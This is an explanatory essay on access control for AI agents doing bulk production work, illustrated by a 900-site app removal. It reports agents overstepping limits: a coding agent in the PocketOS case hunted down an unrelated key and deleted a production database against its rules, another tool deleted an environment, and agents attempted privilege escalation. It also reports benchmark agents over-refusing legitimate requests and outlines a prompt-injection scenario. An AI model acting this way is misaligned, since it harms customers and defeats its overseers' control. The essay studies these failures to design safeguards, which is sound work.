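# Governing AI automation that has more access than any single person

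## What the jobs are and why no one person has the access

Companies that run large computer services limit what each employee can do to them. Some work on those services requires more access than any one employee has, so companies give that access to a program. For decades that program was a script, a fixed list of instructions that an engineer wrote and tested beforehand. Increasingly it is an agent, an AI system that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools. The obvious safeguard, limiting the agent to what its human user is allowed to do, would stop it from finishing the work.

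### Tenants, permissions and roles

Much business software runs as a service shared by many customers, and each customer's separate part of it is called a tenant. Microsoft's *Considerations for multitenant control planes*, a design guide for companies that build such services, gives the example of a bookkeeping system that stores many tenants' financial records. Customers enter and view their records through the data plane. The company that runs the system uses a control plane to create, configure and maintain the tenants' databases. Both planes are part of production, which means the live systems customers depend on, as opposed to the copies engineers use for testing.

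A permission is a right, recorded in a system, to perform a specific operation on a specific resource, such as reading one tenant's invoices or restarting one server. Large companies have too many permissions to grant one at a time, so administrators group them into roles such as "customer support" and assign people to those roles. Programs also get permissions, through service accounts, which belong to a program or job rather than a person.

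Under the principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, a person or program should get only the permissions its task needs. Practice falls well short of this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several clouds used 1% of the permissions they held, and a count in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more permissions than they needed. A company can therefore be wrong in believing that none of its staff could reach every tenant.

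### Three kinds of job

Maintenance across tenants is the most routine of these jobs. Microsoft's guide lists deleting or archiving old data, managing database indexes, and replacing the secrets and certificates that programs use to identify themselves. It suggests that a team can manage fewer than about five to ten tenants by hand. Beyond that, the work takes many hours, and staff start doing the same task in slightly different ways, which causes faults. Automating the work concentrates access, because a control plane may hold the keys to every tenant, and an attacker who gets into it may get into all of them.

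Bulk operations act on a fleet, the machines that a company runs as one group. At Google, automation handles the repair, installation and decommissioning of datacentre machines, and Google attributes its strong preference for automation partly to the planetary scale of its services. Even updating a configuration file on a set of web servers can be a fleet job. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, gives the example of a program that sends the new file to a few trial servers, checks their health, and then moves gradually through the rest. The program needs permission to change the file on every server.

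Repair is less predictable, because a fault that appears in one team's service may begin in another's. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft cloud network that spans hundreds of datacentres, where one misconfigured device can cause a regional outage. More than 30 tools serve that network, and the team that owns each tool writes its access policy. The paper's sample role for a network operations engineer covers three of these tools (a map of the network, a gateway to its devices and a workflow engine) and grants read-only access to each. An engineer with this role can trace a fault across team boundaries but needs more access to fix it.

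### Why companies withhold this reach

Companies limit each person's access mostly because people make mistakes. Barrett and colleagues ask engineers to consider how many of the commands they type during an outage could make it worse with one slip or bad paste. Google's guidance on reliability adds that the rate of human error rises with the complexity of the task. Few tasks are more complex than an emergency repair. Training can't eliminate these mistakes, so companies limit the damage each one can do. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much damage a single mistaken or malicious action can cause. Microsoft's security benchmark cites blast radius as a reason to keep the number of highly privileged accounts small.

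The same limits help prevent theft. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri) gives the example of a purchasing office. An employee who orders goods may also record the invoice, but must not be able to authorise the payment, or they could pay for goods that never existed. Banks and armed forces have long had the "two-man rule" for similar reasons. Computer scientists adopted it in the 1970s as "separation of privilege", and it is now usually called separation of duties.

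An honest employee's access can be misused through a stolen account or coercion. A criminal who tricks an engineer into giving up a password, or blackmails one, can do only what that engineer could do. Barrett and colleagues also warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager. Google has gone further than most and is working to remove all direct human access to production.

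Every limit on access slows somebody's legitimate work. Barrett and colleagues advise companies to sort data and operations by risk and focus on those where wrongly granting access would do the most harm. Access to every tenant at once ranks highest in any such sorting.

### The problem stated exactly

The problem arises when no one on the staff holds all the permissions that a job needs.

Li and colleagues studied a more general condition, which they call a static separation of duty policy. It requires that no k − 1 people together hold all the permissions for a sensitive task, so the task takes at least k people. Setting k to 2 gives the condition above, which is easy to check by computing each person's permissions and checking whether anyone's cover R. For arbitrary k, the check is intractable in general (coNP-complete).

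In real systems, some permissions let their holder grant others, but the formal model treats permissions as unrelated. An access administrator who could quietly give herself all of R should count as holding it. Permissions also change over time. Li and colleagues imagine a clerk, Bob, who places an order, then loses the right to order and gains the right to pay. He can now pay for his own order even though he never held both rights at once, and a check of current permissions will miss this.

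The condition can hold in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

- *Split access.* The staff hold all of R between them, but nobody holds it alone. Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2009), in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, give the example of a finance office with five staff, where releasing money takes three permissions: to endorse the request, to issue the cheque and to log the transaction. No one has all three. The office can lose any two of the five and still pay, but if the three people who can endorse are all away, it cannot.
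- *Program-only access.* No employee holds some part of R, and only a program does. A control plane that stores every tenant's keys, in a vault that no member of staff can open, is the standard case. Here even the whole staff acting together could not do the job by hand.
- *Capped access.* Someone may perform each step, but nobody may perform so many. Barrett and colleagues list bulk reading and bulk deletion as actions to test separately from reading and deletion, and one of the rules in Malik and colleagues' system confines an operation to at most ten devices. A plain list of permissions can hide a cap of this kind. Someone who may delete any record looks on paper like someone who may delete all of them, unless the system records the bulk operation as a permission in its own right.

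A similar but more familiar problem arises when an agent has more access than the person using it, but not more than everyone. Suppose a junior analyst asks an agent to delete a database. The agent and the database administrator have permission to do this, but the analyst does not. The problem can be solved by limiting the agent to the analyst's permissions or by sending the request to the administrator. Malik and colleagues take the first approach. Their system gives an agent only the access that its human user, its own role and the circumstances of the task all allow. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly describes a task grant as one that "delegates part of the user's authority" to the agent. When no h holds R, no user has all of R to delegate, and there is no administrator to send the request to.

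### An example: 900 sites and 18 engineers

A company hosts websites for 900 customers, called tenants. All 900 sites have an app that the company has retired, and an agent must remove it. The company's 18 engineers each look after 50 sites and may access only those. No two engineers share a site, so together they cover all 900.

Here R consists of 900 permissions, one to remove the app from each site, and each of the 18 engineers holds 50 of them. The job therefore takes all 18 engineers, and a single absence stops it, whereas the agent can do it alone. An engineer's worst mistake with these permissions can spoil 50 sites, and the agent's can spoil all 900. Bob's trick also works here. If the company rotated one engineer through all 18 portfolios, that engineer could remove the app from every site without ever holding more than 50 permissions at a time.

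Small changes turn the example into the other two cases. If removal also means destroying an encryption key that only the control plane's service account can reach, part of the job is program-only. If every engineer may open any of the 900 sites but change no more than 50 in a day, the access is capped. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that limits on each agent do not add up to a limit on the task. Two agents that may each make one purchase can make two between them. Eighteen copies of an agent could change all 900 sites in a day while each obeyed its cap of 50.

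### What changes when an agent replaces a script

A short script could do this job by running the same removal command on each of 900 sites and recording the result. A colleague could read it before it ran and work out R. Malik and colleagues argue that ordinary automation got access to production because it was deterministic, open to review and bounded in what it could do.

An agent starts from a goal and is, in Wei and Xiong's phrase, "a subject that writes its own program". This undercuts the premise of least privilege, which is that someone knows which permissions the task needs. An agent asked to remove the app might uninstall it site by site, or it might delete each site and rebuild it from a backup without the app. Both plans meet the request, but only the second needs permission to delete a customer's site. R is therefore unsettled until the agent has a plan, and it can change if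 the agent revises the plan halfway. A company that wants the agent to cope with surprises will be tempted to grant it a broad set of permissions in advance.

There is some evidence that agents use the extra access they are given. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. Vetting permissions one at a time does not help much either. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that each permission in a chain may look harmless while the combination is not, since an agent can read an output, transform it, write it somewhere else and trigger the next process.

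An agent may also act differently on the same input. Malik and colleagues attribute this to random sampling when the language model generates text, differences in the rest of the model's context, and updates to the model. This makes a trial run less reliable as a precaution. If a script removes the app correctly from ten sites, the remaining risk comes from how the other 890 sites differ from those ten. An agent might also handle the eleventh site differently even if it is set up like the first ten.

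Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads during its work as an instruction. Suppose a visitor's comment on one of the 900 sites says that maintenance tools must also send the customer list to a certain address. The removal script would treat the comment only as text. An agent that reads the page to find the app may follow the instruction, and it also has permissions for the other 899 sites. Wei and Xiong describe the attack as data attempting to act as authority. They cite research arguing that agents may always be vulnerable to it, and conclude that the defence belongs in access control, not in making models harder to fool. Scripts have injection flaws too, where hostile input runs as code, but a programmer who finds one can usually fix it permanently.

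It is harder to say how often agents overstep in real operations. Malik and colleagues report eight months of production use with more than 20 agents. Their system detected and blocked 47 attempts to escalate privileges, and agents regularly tried to call tools outside their assigned roles because they had hallucinated abilities. There were no unauthorised writes, but these agents could not write to the core platform or to network devices. The result is therefore evidence for the restrictions, and little evidence of how an agent would behave with all of R.

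### The view that the access is the problem

Many engineers would answer that AI is beside the point, since a bad script with the same access does the same harm, and they have good examples. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, a 2018 talk by Perot and Schulman, describes how a Google engineer tried to send one rack of machines from the company's content delivery network to have its disks erased, but a bug in a query sent every machine in that network. Users' queries slowed, Google's internal network became congested, and manual cleanup took two days. In 2022, a maintenance script at the software company Atlassian deleted hundreds of customers' live sites. Barrett and colleagues say that when ordinary automation has broad access to web servers, one bug can bring them all down together, and a thief who steals the automation's credentials has in effect taken every server.

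Amazon has argued the same about an incident that did involve an agent. In December 2025, engineers at its cloud business, AWS, let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make some changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the tool decided it had to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed. Amazon replied that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and came from a misconfigured role, an issue that could arise with any developer tool "(AI powered or not) or manual action". It also said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Fortune (2026) later reported that internal Amazon documents had at first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the incidents. The two accounts of the December outage are compatible,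 since the agent chose to delete the environment and an overly broad role allowed it to.

The objection is right that permissions limit how much can go wrong, whatever is using them, so anything that lowers this limit helps against scripts and agents alike. The Google bug also suggests that Malik and colleagues are too generous to ordinary automation when they write that its execution paths can be exhaustively tested. But the objection misses a difference in what people can catch before the job runs. A careful reviewer had some chance of spotting the faulty query because it could be read in advance. A reviewer who gets the instruction "remove the retired app from all 900 sites" will find nothing wrong with it, and if the agent later does this by deleting and rebuilding the sites, the reviewer will have had no chance to catch that step.

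## On whose authority the agent acts

An agent that removes a retired app from 900 sites changes the sites of 900 customers, which 18 engineers look after, so someone must have the authority to allow it. Usually, the agent has the rights of the person who asked for the work and may do only what that person may do. This rule prevents a well-known kind of misuse, but it also makes the 900-site job impossible, because no single person may change all 900 sites. A company that wants the job done has to find the authority somewhere else.

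### The common rule, premise by premise

Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, a guide for software developers, explains that an application acting for a user may do only what both the user and the application are permitted to do. Microsoft applies the same rule to agents in Business Central, its business management software. For example, an agent with permission to read the list of items can't read it for a user who lacks that permission, and it can't post sales orders for a user who may post them unless it has permission too.

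Many versions add the context, such as the time or the tenant in which the agent is working. Let P be the person's permissions, A the agent's, and C those that the context allows. The agent's effective access E is then

E = P ∩ A ∩ C

An intersection is never larger than any of its parts, so E always lies within P. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) sets out a strict form in which a chain of delegation must connect every agent to a resource, starting with a user who may use that resource. The agent's current session and the delegation itself must also both cover the resource.

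The argument for the rule has three premises:

1. An agent always acts on behalf of a particular person.
2. People who delegate can pass on only rights they already have.
3. The agent has no rights except those that this person passes on.

An agent may therefore do no more than the person it acts for. The agent's own permissions and the context can only restrict it further.

For the 900 sites, R, the set of permissions the job needs, has 900 members. P contains 50 of them whichever engineer makes the request, so E contains at most 50, and at least 850 sites keep the app. Giving the agent more permissions doesn't raise this limit, because it comes from P. If removal also means destroying an encryption key that only the control plane can reach, the agent can't finish the job at any site.

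When an agent in Business Central asks for human help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever answers, who may not be the person who started it. An agent that worked this way on the 900 sites could follow the rule at every moment and still get around it by asking each of the 18 engineers in turn until the whole job was done. One engineer could do much the same by rotating through all 18 portfolios.

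The safest premise is that delegation can't enlarge a right. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns people who let software use their online accounts, defines delegation as the software exercising entitlements that the account holder already has. The premise is almost true by definition, since an engineer with no access to site 612 who somehow gave an agent that access would not be delegating.

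The premise that every action is taken on a person's authority is weaker. Ibrahim and Li insist that agents "must function only with a user delegation", but Microsoft also offers app-only access, in which a program acts with no user signed in. It recommends this for automation and backup, and for data that "can't be scoped to a single user". A nightly backup, for example, runs without anyone in particular requesting it. The engineer who scheduled it may have no right to read most of the files it copies, and it should still cover the same files after she changes teams, so it is hard to treat the backup as acting for her.

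The remaining premise is that the agent has no other source of rights. This is plausible for a personal account, where the account holder has the rights. But an engineer does not own her 50 sites. The company gave her access to do a job and can take it back. A company that can give an engineer 50 permissions can also give a program 900 directly, rather than through an employee. The common rule therefore fails to explain where the authority of a company's own automation comes from, though it is much easier to defend as a safety measure.

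### The confused deputy

The defence goes back to a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy* by Norm Hardy, about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A confused deputy is a program with high permissions that a less privileged party induces to misuse them. In Hardy's case it was a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into a form that a computer can run. The accident came about in six steps:

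1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare's engineers made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language, and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT.
3. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
4. SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records.
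5. A user who had learned that name told the compiler to send its debugging output to BILL.
6. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and let it write. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy notes that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler got its licence. Making the compiler refuse the name BILL would not have been enough, because SYSX contained other sensitive files and might later contain more. The underlying problem was that the compiler "serves two masters", the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate whose authority it was using for a particular file.

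The intersection rule would have prevented the accident, because the user had no permission to write to BILL, so BILL was outside P and therefore outside E. But STAT also needed protection from users, so the rule would have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics too. Tymshare had granted the licence because the compiler had to do work for the company that no user's permissions covered. The same problem arises with every job that needs more access than its requester has. The company must let the program go beyond P, and a requester can then try to influence how the program uses the extra access.

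Suppose the removal agent has permission to edit all 900 sites, and an engineer responsible for sites 1 to 50 asks it to correct a page on site 612. The agent can make the correction, although the engineer does not have permission to. Unlike a removal script with the same permissions, the agent takes requests in ordinary language, and prompt injection gives anyone whose text it reads a chance to make such requests.

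Tymshare first tried letting the compiler "switch hats", choosing which of its two authorities to use for each file. Under the user's authority, the compiler would have failed to open BILL. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protection. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, references that both identify a resource and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would get a capability for STAT alone, and each user would supply one for the debugging file. A user with no capability for BILL could not give the compiler access to it by typing its name.

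For the 900 sites, a company could issue 900 such references, each allowing the agent only to remove the app from one site. The agent then couldn't edit pages on any of the sites, no matter who asked. This works well if removal is a single operation that engineers can define beforehand, but less well if the agent has to improvise, because someone must decide in advance which references it will need.

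The other option is to trust the agent to work out what each requester is entitled to. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests this with simulated office tasks. In one, an agent must pay an invoice to a new recipient, but may open the recipient's confidential bank record only if a check has verified the recipient. Each task has two versions, with the same request but different facts in the company's records. To pass, an agent must do the work in the authorised version and commit no violation in the other.

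The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs. Two configurations of Gemini 4 read protected records too early in about a third of the unauthorised versions, while two configurations of GPT 6.2 rarely did so but refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests. Premature reads made up 78.3% of violations in the unauthorised versions, and wrong decisions by agents that had gathered enough evidence made up only 9.3%. Zhao and Lin chose these tasks partly based on how models performed on them, so the scores probably understate performance on ordinary requests.

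A second experiment is more encouraging. On 12 tasks where the danger was reading too early, Zhao and Lin named the checks that the agent had to make, without revealing the results. Success rates, which had ranged from 30.6% to 86.1% across the four models tested, rose to at least 97.2% for every model. The models could evidently apply an authorisation rule once it was pointed out. But a company can point out rules only for situations it has foreseen, and none of the tasks involved hostile instructions hidden in the records. I would not let an agent with all of R depend on its own judgement here.

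### Four other sources of authority

If nobody has R to delegate, several people might still authorise the job jointly. If all 18 engineers take part, P is the union of their permissions and covers all 900 sites. Ibrahim and Li allow for this with group delegation, which is valid only if, say, three people out of five authorise it. Nobody delegates a permission they lack, but each engineer has reason to think only about her own 50 sites. All 18 may be right that removal is safe for their own sites without anyone having considered whether a shared database can cope with 900 removals in one night. Pooling can also undo separation of duties. If the different people who endorse a payment, issue the cheque and log the transaction all delegate to one agent, that agent can pay out money alone. Pooling also can't supply a permission that none of the staff has.

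The organisation could instead authorise the job itself, through a procedure its staff have reviewed. Whoever starts the procedure then needs only the right to start it. Tymshare's statistics worked this way, and the approach can cover split, program-only and capped access. But reviewers approve a procedure, whereas an agent chooses its own steps. A reviewer who sees only a plan to delete and rebuild the sites may conclude that the job needs permission to delete them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes that agents first look for an adequate plan within their existing permissions, and request any further permissions separately.

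It also distinguishes information that settles a choice within a grant from information that would widen the grant. Suppose the procedure covers every site that has the retired app. The agent may use an inventory to establish that site 612 has the app. If it finds a note on that site with a request to delete the old backups too, it may not treat the note as permission.

Customers have a strong claim to be asked, since they would bear much of the harm. Each of the 900 could authorise changes to its own site and withdraw that authority later, which fits the account in *Delegation Rights* better than anything an employee does. But 900 separate consents don't cover the machines that the customers share, or the risk that work on one site poses to others. A customer who refuses to give up the retired app may also endanger others on the same server if the app has a security flaw. The company could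 avoid asking 900 times by putting a general consent to maintenance in its contracts, but it would then again be deciding for itself what counts as maintenance.

Finally, the agent could have a standing mandate with a named owner. Microsoft (2026), in guidance on least privilege for agents, recommends giving each agent its own identity, an explicit purpose and an owner who is responsible for approvals and incidents. This suits work that recurs every week. But an owner with access to 50 sites can't give an agent authority over 900. Naming her establishes who is accountable for the agent, but doesn't explain why it was entitled to act. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where a person without meaningful control is there merely to absorb the blame.

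Mandates also tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it more access than anyone intended. Temporary access with no expiry date becomes permanent. In a separate guide, Microsoft describes the access that agents hold under their own identity as "persistent, accumulative".

### Who may authorise what nobody may do

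Two people can have a power that they may exercise together but may not give away. For example, a bank vault may need two keys, held by different managers, so that two people are present and either can stop the other. If the managers gave both keys to a courier, the courier could open the vault alone. No sensible bank would accept this, even though each manager would be delegating only what they had.

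An agent with the pooled permissions of several people may be able to do alone what used to require more than one of them. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures this change by finding, for each outcome, the smallest groups of people and agents that can bring it about. In its banking example, a case handler can request a payment and a reviewer can approve it, so the smallest group has two members. If the bank lets the case handler pay directly, the smallest group has one.

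One analysis of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file or reading stored credentials, the agent could achieve. In the two modes that require approval, Codex could achieve 597 of them, but 279 of those also required a reviewer. In Full Access mode, it could achieve all 599 alone. Full Access added only two outcomes, but it raised the share that the agent could achieve alone from 53% to 100%. A company that looked only at what the whole system could do would see little difference between the modes.

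The bank's board had the right to make the two-key rule, so it can also change that rule, for example by replacing one key with a time lock or letting a machine move cash at night under an approved procedure. It could not let anyone empty the customers' safe-deposit boxes, because the contents don't belong to the bank. A reasonable general rule is that whoever had the right to impose a limit may authorise an exception, as far as their own rights extend. For the 900 sites, the company may authorise the access it withheld from its engineers, but customers must agree to anything their contracts don't already allow.

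If one administrator can grant the exception alone, that person in effect holds all of R. The company can prevent this by requiring at least as many people to authorise the exception as the original limit required for the act. It also has to replace the limit's protection against mistakes, since an agent with valid authority over 900 sites can still make a mistake on all of them.

Some companies rule out certain exceptions. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, blocks agents from receiving many high-privilege roles, and even an administrator can't consent to them on an agent's behalf.

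### Power that a list of permissions misses

So far P, A and R have been lists of permissions, but *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* identifies two ways in which such lists understate an agent's power.

An agent acts as a gatekeeper when it can approve access for people or other agents without having any itself. Suppose the hosting company gives an agent the job of approving requests for temporary access to sites. The agent has no site permissions of its own, so an auditor looking for agents that can change site 612 will not find it, yet it can open all 900 sites to others. The risk is greater if the approving agent can also influence the agent it approves, because it can both grant access and direct how that access is used. It is also dangerous if the requesting agent can influence the approver. In the paper's example, one agent writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding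 whether to grant the first agent's request.

Agents' permissions can also add up through composition. In the paper's model, agent U can influence agent V if U can write to something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The model keeps only links whose potential reach meets a threshold the company sets. U's effective autonomy is the union of its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach through a chain of such links.

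The paper measures reach by the distance between two resources on a chart of the organisation:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In one example, a treasury agent can write to the wire transfer system and to a queue of signing authorisations. Both belong to Finance, at depth 2, and F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75/32, about 0.055. An engineering agent can read the queue and a sensitive file about software releases. The smallest unit containing both Finance and Engineering is at depth 1, so the treasury agent's effective reach quadruples to 1.75/8, about 0.219, even though its own permissions haven't changed. Each agent stays below the example's individual limit of 0.5, but the pair fails the test because entries in the queue also authorise access to the release file.

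The same thing can happen with the 900 sites if 18 agents have permissions for 50 sites each and a nineteenth agent assigns their work. The nineteenth has no site permissions, but its effective autonomy can cover all 900 sites. Comparing its permissions with its user's would not reveal this.

The method is better for finding arrangements that deserve inspection than for ranking them. It deliberately overcounts influence by treating any two agents that can communicate as able to steer each other, and it ignores the order of events. It also ignores how serious an operation is, so reading a record and deleting it are both at distance zero. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* uses a narrower measure, which counts the operations an agent can cause directly or through the credentials and tool servers it can reach. This is easier to establish but could miss an agent whose power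 comes from persuading other agents.

### Passing work down a chain

When an agent gives part of a job to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions that part needs. Tomašev and colleagues call this privilege attenuation, and apply it to operations as well as resources. The agent in charge of the 900 sites might give each of 18 helpers the right to remove the app from 50 sites. A helper might then give a checking agent the right to view one page. An attacker who takes over the checking agent through hostile text on that page gains very little. Permissions can only shrink along such a chain, so if it starts with an engineer who has access to 50 sites, it can never extend to all 900.

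Tomašev and colleagues also propose "meta-permissions", which govern what permissions an agent may grant to others, since an agent that is good at a task may be a poor judge of other agents. Ibrahim and Li add an optional limit on the length of the delegation chain. A limit of zero forbids further delegation, and a limit of one allows one more step.

In current products, agents often pass on all their permissions to the agents they create, rather than a smaller set. Chen and colleagues measure this by scoring each agent on 599 outcomes, giving it 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 for one that needs another party, and so on, then averaging the scores. Codex in its Ask mode can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with another party, so it scores 0.764, and the agents it creates score the same. Designers can give helpers less access, as Google does in Gemini CLI, where the main agent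 scores 0.527 in its default mode and a helper built for investigation scores 0.115.

Agents usually prove their permissions with tokens, pieces of data that a service checks before carrying out a request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that logs show who delegated the work and who did it. It also describes two ways to reduce a token's permissions. An agent can ask a central server for a token with fewer permissions, which adds delay but keeps control in one place. With formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, an agent can restrict its own token and pass it on without contacting the server.

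An agent can end up with more permission than its user gave it, even when every step works as designed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to one person, Alice. The system turns this into a token that permits sending mail. The mail service checks the token correctly and would let the agent write to anyone.

The same survey proposes a shared record to stop helpers from jointly exceeding a limit that each of them obeys. Each agent reserves part of the total before acting, and the check and reservation happen in one indivisible step. Retries complicate this because the service may already have carried out a request that timed out. Ordinary software avoids repeating the action by resending the request with the same identifier. An agent may instead change its plan or use a different tool, in which case the service cannot detect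 the repeat.

Withdrawing permissions is harder still. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* finds no clear way for a user who cancels the first agent's access to cancel at once all the tokens that other agents have narrowed and passed on. It suggests limiting tokens by number of operations as well as by time, because a fast agent can do a great deal in a few minutes. A helper agent whose token allows 50 removals would then be limited to 50 even if the cancellation never reached it.

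## Service accounts: an identity, a credential and an owner for the job

The agent that removes an app from 900 sites has to log in to each of them. If it used an engineer's login, it would reach only 50 sites, and the records would show its actions there under the engineer's name. Companies had the same problem with scripts decades ago and dealt with it by giving the scripts their own accounts.

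### What a service account is

A service account belongs to a program or a job, whereas a user account belongs to a person. The person logs in with a password and perhaps a code from her phone, and loses the account when she leaves the company. A program usually can't log in that way, so it presents a credential such as a secret string or a certificate. It also has no leaving date, so someone has to decide when its account should end.

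A role, by contrast, identifies nobody. Ten accounts may have the "site maintenance" role, and a good log will still distinguish them.

Some companies now sell separate identities for agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on managing the risks of agents, describe a traceable identity as a unique, verifiable identifier with credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent can't pass on. This would be good practice for a script too, but with an agent the company also needs to record who asked for the work and which model chose the steps. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), an article by a seller of identity software, treats the account holder as a pair, one human and one agent.

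The pairing works when an analyst asks an agent to investigate a server. The 900-site job needs an identity that can hold its own permissions, whether the company calls it a service account or an agent identity.

### From creation to removal

The account for the removal job should start with a written purpose and a named owner, as Microsoft advises for every agent. None of the 18 engineers could do the whole job herself, but any of them could own the account if she had the power to shut it down. An administrator then creates the account, attaches a role that allows only removal of the retired app, and arranges for the program to receive the account's credential.

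While the account is in use, the company periodically replaces the credential so that stolen copies stop working. Engineers call this rotation, and it gets harder as more places hold a copy, because any job with an outdated one will fail. The account's permissions need attention too, and Microsoft recommends reviewing them regularly and getting fresh approval whenever the work changes materially.

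It is less obvious what counts as a change to an agent than to a script. A script does something new only after someone edits it or its inputs, and a reviewer can read the edit. But an agent's behaviour can shift because an AI company updated the model, even if no file at the hosting company has changed. Bengio and colleagues ask model developers to announce such changes, and companies that use the agents to reconfirm that each identity still describes what is running.

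Once the app is gone from the last site, the owner should close the account. Disabling the login may leave tokens that work until they expire, so Microsoft wants a shutdown mechanism that also cancels those tokens, and wants companies to practise using it. Some systems create and destroy agents within minutes, which makes a permanent account for each one impractical. Microsoft's usual answer is to keep one stable identity for the agent and limit how long its permissions last.

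### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

The simplest credential is a long-lived key, a string of characters that works for anyone who presents it until someone cancels it. Programmers often keep these keys in configuration files, where other programs can read them.

The alternative is a credential that lasts minutes or hours and that a separate service issues only to a particular running program. Some platforms also tie the credential to the program's machine environment. Bengio and colleagues cite Google Cloud's agent platform, where this binding prevents agents from reusing stolen credentials.

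In a demonstration that Okta built in its own lab, an analyst asks an agent to investigate a production server on which the agent has no account.

1. The analyst logs in with a password and a further proof of identity.
2. The agent exchanges the analyst's login for a token that names them both.
3. An access service checks the token against its policy for that class of server.
4. The service issues a short-lived certificate and creates a temporary account on the server. A gateway handles the certificate, so the agent never has a readable copy.
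5. The agent connects through the gateway, which is the only route in. When the session ends, the service deletes the temporary account.

The whole sequence took 37 seconds. Nothing remains on the server or the agent's disk for a thief to find later.

A short-lived credential doesn't by itself end standing access, meaning permissions that an account holds all the time. The removal agent could receive a new one-hour token every hour for a year, each with full rights over 900 sites. A thief who copied one token could use it for at most an hour, but the agent itself would have full rights all year. Just-in-time access keeps the permissions off the account until a task needs them. Short lifetimes mostly protect against theft, while just-in-time access also limits the agent's own mistakes. Okta's demonstration combined the two methods.

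### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Cursor made the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database. News coverage confused the companies' roles. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Cursor Railway's code editor. PocketOS's founder and Railway agree that the agent used a Railway key.

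The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a key that would allow the deletion. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent deleted the production volume with a single request, which took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

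Crane at first believed his newest usable backup was three months old. But Railway kept further backups elsewhere, and Crane later said the company restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive learning of the problem.

Crane also wrote that Railway's keys could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists keys for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, and says a project key can be narrowed to a single environment. PocketOS's key covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating keys didn't make the choice obvious. A key limited to staging should not have worked on production. But the keys Abdelwahab describes differ in how much of an account they cover, and the post mentions finer permissions only for apps that connect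 through a separate login system. A key for PocketOS's production environment might still have deleted the volume, so Crane may well be right that keys could not be limited by operation.

Crane knew what the key was for, but Railway's system had no record of its purpose. A service account that could only change web addresses would have enforced that purpose. An expiry date might also have helped, since an expired key doesn't work, wherever it is found. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that nobody had requested, but it broke them.

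Railway's own remedy was to make deletion reversible. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older route that the agent used did not. Abdelwahab reports that this route now has the same delay.

### When the code no longer sets the limit

Keys like Crane's used to do less harm because of the programs that used them. A script that adds web addresses contains no command to delete a volume, so it will not delete one even if its key allows it. In practice, a service account did only what both its permissions and its code allowed, and a reviewer could read the code. Careless permissions were therefore tolerable. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that excess permissions persist because the people and programs that have them rarely use them.

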